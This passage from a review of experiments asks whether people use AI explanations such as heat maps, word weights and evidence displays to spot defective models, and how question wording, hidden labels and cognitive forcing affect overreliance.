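These students seem to have used explanations much better than the dog testers did, perhaps partly because of the questions they were asked. They had already tried to work out what the model was using before they saw the explanations, so they knew what to look for. The question about trust also mentioned the real world, which encourages people to think beyond the photographs.

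The labels helped too, since a snow detector would make both mistakes, and 17 of the 27 students already distrusted the model before they saw any explanation. The four dogs on a tester's screen probably gave no such clue. No group answered the questions twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the photographs.

The two results are also closer than they appear. With two of the three kinds of heat map, the dog testers rated the background-dependent model poorly too. And even people with training can know what a model relies on and still trust it. At least one of the 27 students must have done so, because 25 named snow or the background and 3 trusted the model.

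Idahl and colleagues sort debugging studies by what they ask people to do, and Ribeiro and colleagues used several of these tasks. In one, people recruited online, who were not machine-learning experts, compared two programs that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. The first had learned to use clues such as message headers and authors' names, which made it 94.0% accurate on posts from the newsgroups it was trained on but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about religion. The researchers had removed many of these clues from the second program's training data, and it was 88.6% accurate on the posts and 69.0% accurate on the web pages. Participants saw both programs' explanations side by side and chose the one that would do better in the real world. In every version of the experiment, each with 100 participants, people were good at picking the second program, even though the first was more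 accurate on the newsgroup posts.

This is a problem for the simplest form of the account, because people used explanations even when they were asked about future performance. Perhaps people turn to explanations when the labels do not seem to settle the question. A strange explanation may also be easier to recognise when people compare two models side by side than when a tester sees one model at a time.

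In another task, participants could not get the answer from the labels. They marked words that the worse program should stop using, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, averaging 3.6 minutes each, the retrained programs did much better on the web pages.

### Predicting a model's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used the huskies and wolves again but chose not to ask about trust. Participants studied a biased model's predictions, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its answers for new photographs without any maps. People can do this well only if they have learned what the model uses, although they are not judging whether the model is sound or making a decision with its help.

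The experiment had three sessions, with about 30 people for each kind of map. In the last session, people who had studied no maps correctly predicted the model's answer 62.9% of the time. Those who had studied plain gradient or Integrated Gradients maps were right about 73% of the time, and those who had studied SmoothGrad maps were right 78.0% of the time. The 2020 dog study used the same three methods. Maps that marked eye-catching parts of the photograph, regardless of the model, gave no benefit (61.4%), so the improvement came from what the other maps showed about the model.

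People recruited online can therefore learn from such maps what a biased model depends on, at least when the task requires it. But the maps did not help in every such task. When Colin and colleagues used everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection, half of which the model had misclassified, none of the six kinds of map they tested improved people's predictions overall.

Buçinca and colleagues warn that predicting a model's answers is an artificial task because it forces people to pay attention to the AI. Someone making their own decision can ignore the explanation. In their experiments with photographs of meals, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide about the fat content, while 102 others judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with the AI's explanations.

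The task affected which kind of explanation seemed better, both in people's stated preferences and in their performance. People making the decision themselves were much better at overcoming the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals than when they saw ingredient lists. People predicting the AI's decisions were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 40% and 41% of the time when the explanations contained errors. A researcher who had run only the prediction experiment would have concluded that the kind of explanation made no difference to performance.

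Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people making their own decisions found the ingredient lists tiring and accepted the AI's answer to avoid reading them. If so, the task matters partly because it determines how much effort people make, which overlaps with the view that explanations take too much effort. The experiments also differed in what people knew, since only those predicting the AI's decision had the true fat content.

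The researchers then asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions themselves. Eight preferred the similar meals, as did most of the people who predicted the AI's decision, but not most of those who made their own. Having to talk may have made the 11 examine the explanations more closely. But they were mostly graduate students taking part in person, and may have had different tastes from the online participants.

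### Editing inputs to change the answer

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), the same people did two tasks with the same model, which makes the effect of the task easier to see. The 173 participants worked with programs that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People can tell real reviews from fake ones only about 60% of the time, so these participants, unlike the dog testers, could seldom check the labels for themselves.

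For each review, participants first guessed the program's answer. They then had three minutes to edit the text so that the program became less confident or changed its answer, without altering the experience the review described. They could see the effect of every edit. Explanations appeared during 20 practice reviews but not during the 10 test reviews.

The table gives results for the more complex of the two programs, which used the language model BERT. The word weights came from a simpler program that the researchers trained to imitate it. The figures for guesses include the practice reviews, because participants always guessed before seeing an explanation. The other figures cover only the test reviews.

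| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses | Answers changed by editing | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Word weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Word weights and a list of the most influential words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses, but people who had seen the word weights and the list changed the program's answer two and a half times as often as those who had seen no explanation. Arora and colleagues would have missed this benefit if they had asked only for guesses.

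People also used the highlighting when the task gave them a reason to. They made between 32% and 49% of their deletions and substitutions, depending on the explanation, in the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words. Random editing would have put about 20% there.

Part of the difference between the tasks may come from how they measure knowledge. A guess is either right or wrong. Editing can reveal partial knowledge because it allows many attempts and produces a confidence score after each one. Someone who has learned that the program associates "my family" with fake reviews can delete those words, but may still be unable to guess how it will weigh everything else in a review. A rating of whether a model is ready to sell could hide partial knowledge in the same way a guess does.

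### What the question cannot explain

In the 2022 dog study by Adebayo and colleagues, even participants with a warning about spurious signals rejected the defective model only when they had concept scores. If the question were the whole problem, the other warned participants should also have found the fault, since they knew what to look for. Those who rejected the model answered the same question about deployment as everyone else, so the question did not prevent people from acting on an explanation.

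A defender of the account could reply that the warning changed what participants knew, not what the researchers asked them. Some may have spotted the tag and still thought the model good enough to deploy. But the researchers' measurements suggest that the heat maps failed for another reason, which is that they barely differed between defective and sound models. The researchers compared maps of dog photographs containing the tag with an ideal map that gave all the importance to the tag. On the visual-similarity index from the 2020 study, SmoothGrad maps from the defective models scored 0.76, and those from sound models scored 0.73.

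By this measure, the maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the model was not using it as when it was. A person using the maps to judge whether each model relied on the tag might well answer yes for both. The index is a crude guide to what people see, but if two models' explanations look the same, a tester cannot tell the models apart from them, however the question is worded. Concept scores produced fewer false alarms in the researchers' tests, which may be why they were the exception.

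### A study that would isolate the wording

None of these experiments changed only the question in a model debugging task. A study that did could use the sound and background-dependent dog models from 2020 and show everyone the same photographs and labels. Participants would answer one of three questions, chosen at random:

- Is this model ready to be sold to customers?
- Would it name these breeds correctly in photographs taken somewhere else?
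- Which parts of the photograph is it using?

Half of each group would see heat maps and the other half only labels. Everyone would then answer the same question, whether to approve the model for use on customers' photographs, because answers to three different questions are hard to compare. They could give as many reasons as they liked.

If the question's wording matters, people who had thought about other places or about what the model was using should approve the background-dependent model less often than people who had thought about selling it. Both groups should approve the sound model equally often. The gap in approval of the background-dependent model should also be larger among people who saw the maps. If it were just as large among people who saw only labels, the question would have made people more suspicious without making them better at using explanations.

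## Whether people use explanations when the labels are hidden

If people can read explanations but labels distract them, they should learn more from an explanation when they cannot see the label. If explanations contain little that people can read, hiding the label should leave them with almost no information. The accounts based on effort, anchoring and task design all give some reason to expect that people will learn more from explanations when labels are hidden. The view that labels are better evidence does not, because it implies that people already learn what they can from explanations.

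People may still be less accurate overall when the label is hidden, because a good model's label is useful information. A fair test therefore compares how much an explanation helps people with and without the label. If seeing the label makes people use the explanation less, the explanation should help more when the label is hidden. Most of the evidence comes from AI-assisted decision tasks, and none of it comes from model debugging.

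### The same explanation with and without a label

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, varied how much help a model gave people in judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. At each level of help, 80 people judged 20 reviews apiece and earned a small bonus for every right answer. The model gave each word a weight and added up the weights.

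Some participants saw the ten most heavily weighted words in a review, either highlighted in one colour or shaded by weight. The shading did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake", because that would have revealed the label. Others saw two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake.

| Help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Similar reviews, no label | Slightly higher, but not significantly |
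| Highlighted words, no label | Slightly higher (significant) |
| Heat map, no label | Slightly higher (significant), but below 61.9% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and heat map | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| The model alone | 87% |

These results do not suggest that showing people the label makes them use the heat map less. The heat map raised accuracy by 10.6 points for people who had the label. Lai and Tan call the gain slight for people without the label. It must have been less than 10.8 points, because people with only the heat map did significantly worse than people with only the label.

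The larger gain seems to have come mainly from people being more willing to accept a label that was usually right, rather than from careful reading. People who had the label and the heat map followed the label 78.7% of the time. Someone who followed it that often at random would be right about 71% of the time, close to the 72.5% they achieved. Random highlighting also made people more willing to follow the label, though to a lesser extent (73.4%).

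Lai and Tan suspect that even the slight gain from highlighting alone depended on three practice reviews whose answers participants had learned. One participant noticed that the fake practice review was full of the words "my" and "I", and looked for the same pattern afterwards. Participants shown similar reviews without a label spent the longest on the study, 14.4 minutes on average, but still did not do significantly better than people with no help, so lack of effort does not obviously explain the poor results.

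People did not weigh the labels especially well. Lai and Tan falsely told some groups that the model was only 50% accurate, which would make its labels worthless. Those groups still followed the labels more and did better than people who were given no accuracy figure. The effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that 50% meant five correct answers out of ten.

### Good and bad heat maps beside the same predictions

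The reverse test is to keep the predictions and spoil the explanations. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, did this with 1,058 people, who guessed the ages of people in photographs. This was also an AI-assisted decision task. The predictions always came from the same good model, but the heat maps came from one of three sources:

- The model that had made the predictions. Its maps mostly marked the eyes, lines on the face and the area around the mouth and nose.
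- A model trained on photographs whose background brightness changed with the person's age. Its maps often marked the background as well as the face.
- A random generator, which put coloured patches near the edge of the picture whatever the photograph showed.

The researchers also hid the prediction from some groups. The table gives the average error in years, so lower is better.

| Explanation | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
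|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Maps from the predicting model | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| Maps from a less accurate model | 10.2 | Not tested |
| Maps from the background-dependent model | Not tested | 8.5 |
| Random maps | Not tested | 8.7 |
| Written guide to the important parts of a face | 9.4 | Not tested |

Seeing the model's prediction made people more accurate, but adding a map to the prediction did not significantly change their accuracy or their trust in the model, whichever map was used. Chu and colleagues measured trust as the distance between a person's guess and the model's. With random maps, guesses were about half a year further from the model's than with no map, with an uncertainty range from a third of a year closer to a year and a half further. People may therefore have trusted the model moderately less, but they clearly did not abandon it.

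Some participants who saw random maps noticed the problem. One wrote that the model did badly at recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". The dog testers may have done something similar with a model that named every breed correctly. Trusting the predictions was the right decision here, because they came from a good model and the random maps were unrelated to it. Many others saw little wrong with the maps. When participants rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, the random maps averaged 4.71 out of 7 and the real ones 5.37.

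The table also shows that maps from the predicting model reduced the average error by 0.3 years when the prediction was hidden and by 0.4 years when it was visible. Neither gain is distinguishable from zero. This fits the view that the maps contained little people could use. Most adults already know that wrinkles are a sign of age, so a map that marks wrinkles gives them no new information.

The written guide may be an exception. Chu and colleagues counted how often 200 maps marked each part of the face and told one group the result. After adjustment for differences between participants and photographs, the guide reduced errors by 1.2 years, compared with 1.8 years for the prediction. The maps may therefore have contained useful information that people could not extract one picture at a time. However, the unadjusted average errors for the guide and the maps differ by only 0.3 years, and the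 guide might have worked just because it gave advice on judging ages.

### What people can read from an explanation alone

*HIVE* tested more directly what people can learn without category names. Participants saw one photograph with four explanations, each for a different category the model had considered, and had to choose the explanation that belonged to the correct category. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each version of the experiment had 50 participants. The task resembles an AI-assisted decision, except that people chose among four answers instead of accepting or rejecting one.

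Two of the methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heat maps. Grad-CAM marks the regions of a photograph that contribute to predicting a category. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches, so its maps show that evidence directly. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are classifiers that compare parts of the photograph with patches from training images.

| Photographs and method | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
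|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Birds, BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 54.5% | Not tested |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 33.8% | Not tested |
| Everyday objects, Grad-CAM | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Everyday objects, BagNet | 38.4% | 26.0% |

The left-hand column shows that people can learn something from an explanation without a label, but the right-hand column suggests that they mostly learn which category the model chose, not whether that choice was correct. When the model was wrong about a bird, people with Grad-CAM maps identified the category it had chosen 53.6% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing, but found the correct category only 26.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues' theory predicts this for people who don't know the subject, and few participants would have known the 200 bird species.

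Telling people the true category did not help. In a second version with everyday objects, participants also saw the name of the object in the photograph. When the model was right, participants with Grad-CAM maps were right 49.2% of the time, compared with 51.2% without the name. The difference could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that the name may have led people to prefer whichever map covered the object most neatly.

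*HIVE* may underrate the two methods that use patches. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the experiment sorted the patches by category and hid the scores the model gives them, so participants did not see the process the model actually follows. The objection does not apply to the heat maps.

People do better when they can learn the model's behaviour first, at least if the explanation is accurate. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. The task did not involve debugging the AI or using its help to make a decision. One bump in each line decided the AI's answer, which was class A if the bump was a peak and class B if it was a valley. Each line had many other peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heat map, which showed where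 the deciding bump was but not which class the AI would choose.

Participants practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's answer after each prediction, and then made predictions for 20 more without seeing its answers. The researchers varied how much of the highlighted area covered the right part of the line.

| Overlap with the deciding part of the line | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
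| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The averages don't show how much scores varied in the group with perfect maps, where 23 of the 51 people were right at least 80% of the time and many of the others did little better than guess. So some people can learn what a model depends on from heat maps alone, but many cannot, even when the map is perfect and the rule is simple. With 70% overlap or less, nobody scored above 75%, which suggests that a moderately inaccurate map can be nearly useless to everyone.

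Baer and colleagues also asked participants what pattern the AI used. Of the 23 successful people with perfect maps, only 12 described it correctly, while nine named something else and two named nothing. This matters for debugging because a tester may have to say what is wrong with a model. People's sense of understanding was a weak guide. Among those with perfect maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 37% of those with the worst maps.

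### When a recommendation discourages learning

The best evidence that seeing an answer can keep people from using an explanation comes from *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022). Participants saw pictures of two meals and were asked which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. For some questions, a simulated AI gave a short fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. In one experiment the AI also recommended an answer, and in another it gave only the fact.

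Each fact was relevant to three questions. Participants answered one question before they saw the fact, one with the AI's help, and one later without help. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

learning = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who rose from 50% to 70% would score 0.4. If someone's percentage fell, the researchers divided the change by the first percentage instead. In both experiments, the comparison was with questions on which people only found out afterwards whether they had been right.

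| AI's help | Learning with the AI | Learning without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and fact (251 people) | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.017 |
| Fact only (221 people) | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.204 |

People learned almost nothing extra from the fact when it came with a recommendation, but they learned a good deal when it came alone. Gajos and Mamykina found the same when they repeated the experiment with new participants. Removing the recommendation did not seem to reduce people's accuracy on the questions where they had help, where the measured improvement was 0.422 with the fact alone and 0.341 with both.

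This fits the effort account, because people can simply accept a recommendation, but must look for the avocado themselves if they are given only a fact about avocados. People who said they enjoy thinking hard also learned more from the facts alone than people who did not (0.388 versus 0.255).

The result may not apply directly to heat maps. It comes from comparing two experiments with different participants, and an arrow on the screen pointed to the recommendation in one and to the fact in the other. The AI was also always right, so participants had no mistakes to catch. Most importantly, the "explanation" was a plain statement about food that anyone could apply, not a description of how a model worked.

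### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that AI tools for difficult decisions stop recommending answers. Miller argues that a recommendation fixes people's attention on one option, and that a conventional explanation then only justifies that option. Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each plausible option and lets the person choose which to examine. In Miller's example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven diagnoses to three. A doctor who asks about one of them learns that the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it.

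Miller intends this for important decisions that people have time to consider, and treats checking a model as a separate use of explanations. Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore this evidence too, but replies that they will have more control and that good decision-makers already weigh options one by one.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. For each feature of a house, such as its age, the evidence for a price was the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

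weight of evidence = log [ P(feature, if the price is high) / P(feature, if it is not) ]

A positive number is evidence for a high price, and a negative number is evidence against it. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about the predicted price. The other two groups saw no prediction: the second saw the same evidence as the first, and the third saw the evidence about all three prices. The model was wrong about half of the 12 houses.

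| Display | Chose the model's answer when it was right | Chose the model's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% |
| Evidence about all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% |

Hiding the prediction made people agree with the model less often, but the drop was almost the same whether the model was right or wrong. The gap in agreement between right and wrong answers was about 8 points with the prediction and 5 without it, so hiding the prediction did not help people tell them apart. With evidence about all three prices, the gap was 22 points.

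A follow-up with 95 people, who explained each choice in writing, suggests why merely hiding the prediction failed. Participants often ignored the evidence and judged the house by its features, apparently because they could not tell which price the evidence was about. An explanation can be hard to interpret without the answer it explains. Le and colleagues think this is why their result differs from that of Gajos and Mamykina, who gave people facts about food that were easy to connect to a choice of meal.

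Removing the prediction only partly explains the success of the third display. People in that group also had three times as much evidence, and they could often work out which price the model favoured by comparing the three. The evidence could also mislead them. For one house, the correct answer was high but all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and everyone in the follow-up who saw this display chose medium.

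*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* found no benefit. Its 375 participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Help | Brier score |
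|---|---|
| None | 0.200 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence that people had to open themselves | 0.230 |

The display closest to Miller's proposal, in which people opened the evidence themselves, had the worst score, but the differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.154). The evidence improved the score slightly for people without a recommendation and worsened it for people with one. This would be expected if people use evidence less when they have a recommendation, but it may well be chance. People had at least spent time on the evidence, since those who could see it took 52 to 57 seconds over each estimate, compared with 41 for those who had no help or only a recommendation.

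### Hiding the labels in a debugging task

None of these experiments hid the labels in a model debugging task. The 2022 dog study by Adebayo and colleagues had a group that saw predictions without explanations, but no group that saw explanations without predictions. The results from assisted decisions may not carry over to debugging. A person pricing a house needs to know which price the evidence supports, but a tester who sees a heat map highlight the canyon can suspect a defect without knowing which breed the model predicted.

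An experiment could test whether people use explanations when the labels are hidden. It could use three of the dog models from 2020: the sound one, the one that relied on the background, and the one with the reset last layer, whose defect shows in the labels. Some testers would see the photographs with labels and heat maps, some with heat maps only, and some with labels only. Everyone given heat maps would be told that they mark what counted towards the model's own answer. The experimenters should ask whether the model would name the breeds correctly in photographs taken somewhere else, because people cannot judge whether a product works if they cannot see its output.

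The relevant result is the gap between the ratings of the sound model and a defective one. The defective model's rating alone could mislead. Correct labels are good evidence that a model is not completely broken, as the likelihood-ratio example showed, so hiding them might lower the ratings of sound and defective models alike.

For the background-dependent model, the accounts predict different gaps:

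| If this is true | Gap with labels and maps | Gap with maps only |
|---|---|---|
| Labels crowd out maps that people can read | Small | Large |
| People cannot read the maps | Small | Small |
| People read the maps and already give them proper weight | Depends on how informative the maps are | About the same |

Nearly everyone should reject the model with the reset layer when they can see its labels. If testers also reject it from the maps alone, the maps contained a usable warning, which people in the 2020 study may have overlooked because the wrong labels were enough to reject the model. If testers can't identify the problem from the maps, those people missed nothing useful by relying on the labels.

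A larger gap without labels would be evidence against the view that people already use both kinds of evidence well, but it would not show how the labels had interfered. Recording how long testers look at the maps would help. If they look much longer when the labels are hidden, they had probably been using the labels to save effort. If they look equally long but judge the same odd map more harshly, the correct labels had more likely been leading them to excuse it.

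## Whether making people engage with explanations helps them find defects

Cognitive forcing changes an interface so that people have to think before they can accept an AI's answer. Forcing people to engage with explanations should help them find more defects if they neglect useful explanations because reading them takes effort, but it should only slow them down if the explanations contain nothing they can use.

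Neither an improvement nor a failure to improve would be conclusive by itself. People made to engage with an explanation may find more defects because they look harder at the photograph, without learning anything from the explanation. If they don't find more, lack of effort could still be part of the problem, because people who have to study a heat map may still not know what a highlighted canyon implies.

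### Deciding first, waiting and asking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took the idea from medicine, where checklists and pauses make doctors reconsider a diagnosis. They tested it with an AI-assisted task in which participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. Participants had about ten options for each choice.

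A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace in each meal and listed the ingredients it had recognised. It also offered four replacements, showing how much each would reduce the carbohydrate and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. Careful readers could catch this mistake because the list left out an ingredient they could see on the plate.

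Some participants had no AI. Others had one of two ordinary displays, which presented the suggestion and explanation immediately. One of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The remaining three displays used cognitive forcing:

- **Deciding first:** people made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- **Waiting:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before its suggestion appeared.
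- **Asking:** people saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.

The analysis covered 199 people, who each tried one or two of these displays. The table groups the two ordinary displays together and the three forcing designs together, because the researchers found no significant differences within either group.

| Result | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
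| Found the main source of carbohydrate, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best choice of both ingredients, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best choice of both when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing designs reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 64% to 48% (p = 0.003). But people who didn't see the AI's suggestions still did much better than people with a forcing design on meals where those suggestions were wrong.

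Overall accuracy did not improve. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. People with the forcing designs therefore seem to have rejected some correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, which cancelled most of the benefit.

Waiting may have helped because it came before people saw the AI's answer. In Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, where the answer was already on the screen, extra time barely weakened its influence.

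The results support the view that people accept an AI's answers partly to save effort, but they don't show that forcing made people use the explanations. Buçinca and colleagues did not measure whether people read the explanations, and no group had a forcing design without them. Someone who spent the 30 seconds looking at the plate could have found the rice without reading anything.

### Who benefits and who objects

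Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people disliked the designs that worked best. This conclusion rests mainly on correlations. People who did better when the AI was wrong trusted it less and were less keen to use the system. But anyone who notices an AI's mistakes has good reason to trust it less, whatever they think of the interface.

The average ratings are weaker evidence of dislike. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 with the forcing designs and 3.78 with the ordinary displays, and their trust at 3.72 and 3.91 respectively. Neither difference was significant. People found the forcing designs more complex but did not find the task harder.

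The researchers also split participants at the median score on a short questionnaire about how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct choices from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it more. The rise among the others, from 3% to 6%, was not significant.

Forcing helped both groups with the simpler question of which ingredient to remove. It raised accuracy from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% among the others. The evidence that the first group benefits more therefore comes mostly from the harder measure, and the researchers report no direct test of whether the two groups' gains differed.

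People who enjoy thinking were not less prone to overreliance. With the ordinary displays, they accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for other people. But the others were no better at finding the right ingredient, and more often chose a different wrong one.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried cognitive forcing on longer pieces of AI work. They asked 214 people to review the AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a meeting. A plan is similar to an explanation because it sets out the steps behind the draft. Three of the plans had a planted fault: a missing step, a wrong step or irrelevant steps. Reviewing the plans and drafts was closer to making an AI-assisted decision than to debugging a model.

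One group answered a question about what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

The researchers counted someone as overreliant if their written feedback accepted a faulty plan or draft. Overreliance was lowest among people whose exercise was to consider the AI's assumptions and highest among those whose exercise was to consider what might change, a significant difference (p = 0.008). But neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise, so the comparison doesn't show that either exercise reduced overreliance.

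An appendix adds to the doubt because its results reverse the order of the unadjusted ones. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report accuracy rates of 33% for people who considered assumptions, 52% for those who did no exercise and 58% for those who considered what might change. Faulty plans were also harder to judge than sound ones in the unadjusted results, but easier in the adjusted results. Both reversals would follow if the adjusted analysis had mistakenly counted wrong judgments as right.

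The study found no sign that making people do an exercise led them to reject sound plans or drafts. People who did no exercise rejected them most often, though the differences between groups were not significant.

Interviews with another 12 people suggest how the exercises could help. One person had skimmed a draft and did not know how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed access to information missing from the source material. Participants often reread the source material during the exercises, so some of the benefit may come from checking the source rather than studying the plan.

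Ghosh and colleagues also describe other research published in 2025 on explanations that deliberately leave something out so that people have to work out the rest. They report that this approach also reduced overreliance.

### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

Showing people how a model works does not ensure that they notice when it goes wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people across four experiments estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw its formula, which included $350,000 for each bathroom. Unlike a heat map, the formula described completely and exactly how the model worked.

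The important test was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it did not account for the odd ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Everyone saw the same prediction. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected the overestimate less than people who could not (p = 0.003). The result was the same in the second experiment, which used new participants and lower prices.

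The formula did contain evidence of the defect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from it that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartments. Participants, who were busy pricing apartments, did not use the formula that way. The researchers suspect that people overlooked the strange combination of rooms because the numbers overwhelmed them.

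In the third experiment, people estimated all 12 apartment prices before they knew there was a model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time the researchers detected no difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't. Estimating first may have made people look more closely at each apartment. But the third experiment also dropped a step from the earlier ones, in which participants guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those guesses may have acted as anchors, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered.

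People who decide before seeing a model's prediction can still be influenced by the model. In a pilot study, participants estimated an apartment's price, saw the model's prediction for it, and then moved on to the next apartment. Those who were shown a simple two-part formula made initial estimates closer to the model's predictions than other participants did, probably because they had learned the formula from earlier apartments.

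The fourth experiment tested a message telling people that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and that they should take this into account. The message led people to correct the model more on both unusual apartments (p < 0.001 for each). Among those who saw the message, the formula no longer made a detectable difference.

The message drew attention to the apartment, not the formula. Among people who got the message, those who could see the formula did no better than those who could not. The improvement therefore seems to have come from looking at the input, with no sign that people used the explanation.

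Such messages would be of little use for the background-dependent dog model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, but the dog photographs had the same scenery as the training data, so the second model would not have flagged a beagle in front of a canyon.

### A structured search for faults

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that structure helps people find defects. AAR/AI, or After-Action Review for AI, is a procedure based on the US Army's method of reviewing training exercises. The participants' task was close to model debugging because they looked for faults in an AI's reasoning, but they did not have to judge whether the AI as a whole was sound.

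The 65 participants had experience with strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. They watched an AI player lose a game based on *StarCraft II*. At two points in the game, they studied a diagram of the moves the AI had considered, the situations it expected to follow, and its estimated chances of winning. The diagrams contained ten faults based on real errors by the AI, some of which the researchers had exaggerated to make them easier to notice.

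In one fault, the AI predicted that it would gain two units of the same kind in one round, although it had only one building that could make them, and that building could make only one per round. In another, it estimated its chance of winning at 0.1% after one move and more than 99% after a nearly identical one. People had to read the diagram to find these faults, because the AI's moves alone would not have revealed them.

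Everyone received the same diagrams and had to predict the AI's next move before seeing it. People who followed the procedure also said why they thought the AI had made its move and what they would change. They then had to finish each row of the diagram before starting another. For every problem they reported, they had to answer questions and could add a label. The others could move around the diagram freely.

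| Average result | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a fault | 18% | 12% |

People who followed the procedure found nearly three times as many faults. Khanna and colleagues also say these people were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in probability.

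A larger share of reports was also correct with the procedure, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.046). Guessing more often would find more faults, but it would not raise this share. Judging by the averages, people using the procedure also made about 11 reports each that matched none of the ten faults, compared with between five and six without it. Some of these may have been reasonable complaints, because the researchers had told participants that anything they considered a problem was a problem.

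People found more faults with the same diagrams when they had to examine them systematically, which suggests that explanations contain something people can use. But people who followed the procedure still missed about three-quarters of the faults, so lack of engagement was not the only obstacle.

The study cannot show which part of the procedure helped. The procedure may have made people try harder, but its structure may also have given them a way to search the diagram, which the other participants had to work out for themselves. The study also cannot show how people would treat a sound AI, because every participant examined a faulty one and knew that it would lose.

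### Making explanations easier to understand

Designers can reduce the effort an explanation requires instead of demanding more effort from people. This worked in a maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where a highlighted route was more useful than written directions. With most explanations, though, the hard part is working out what the highlighted material means.

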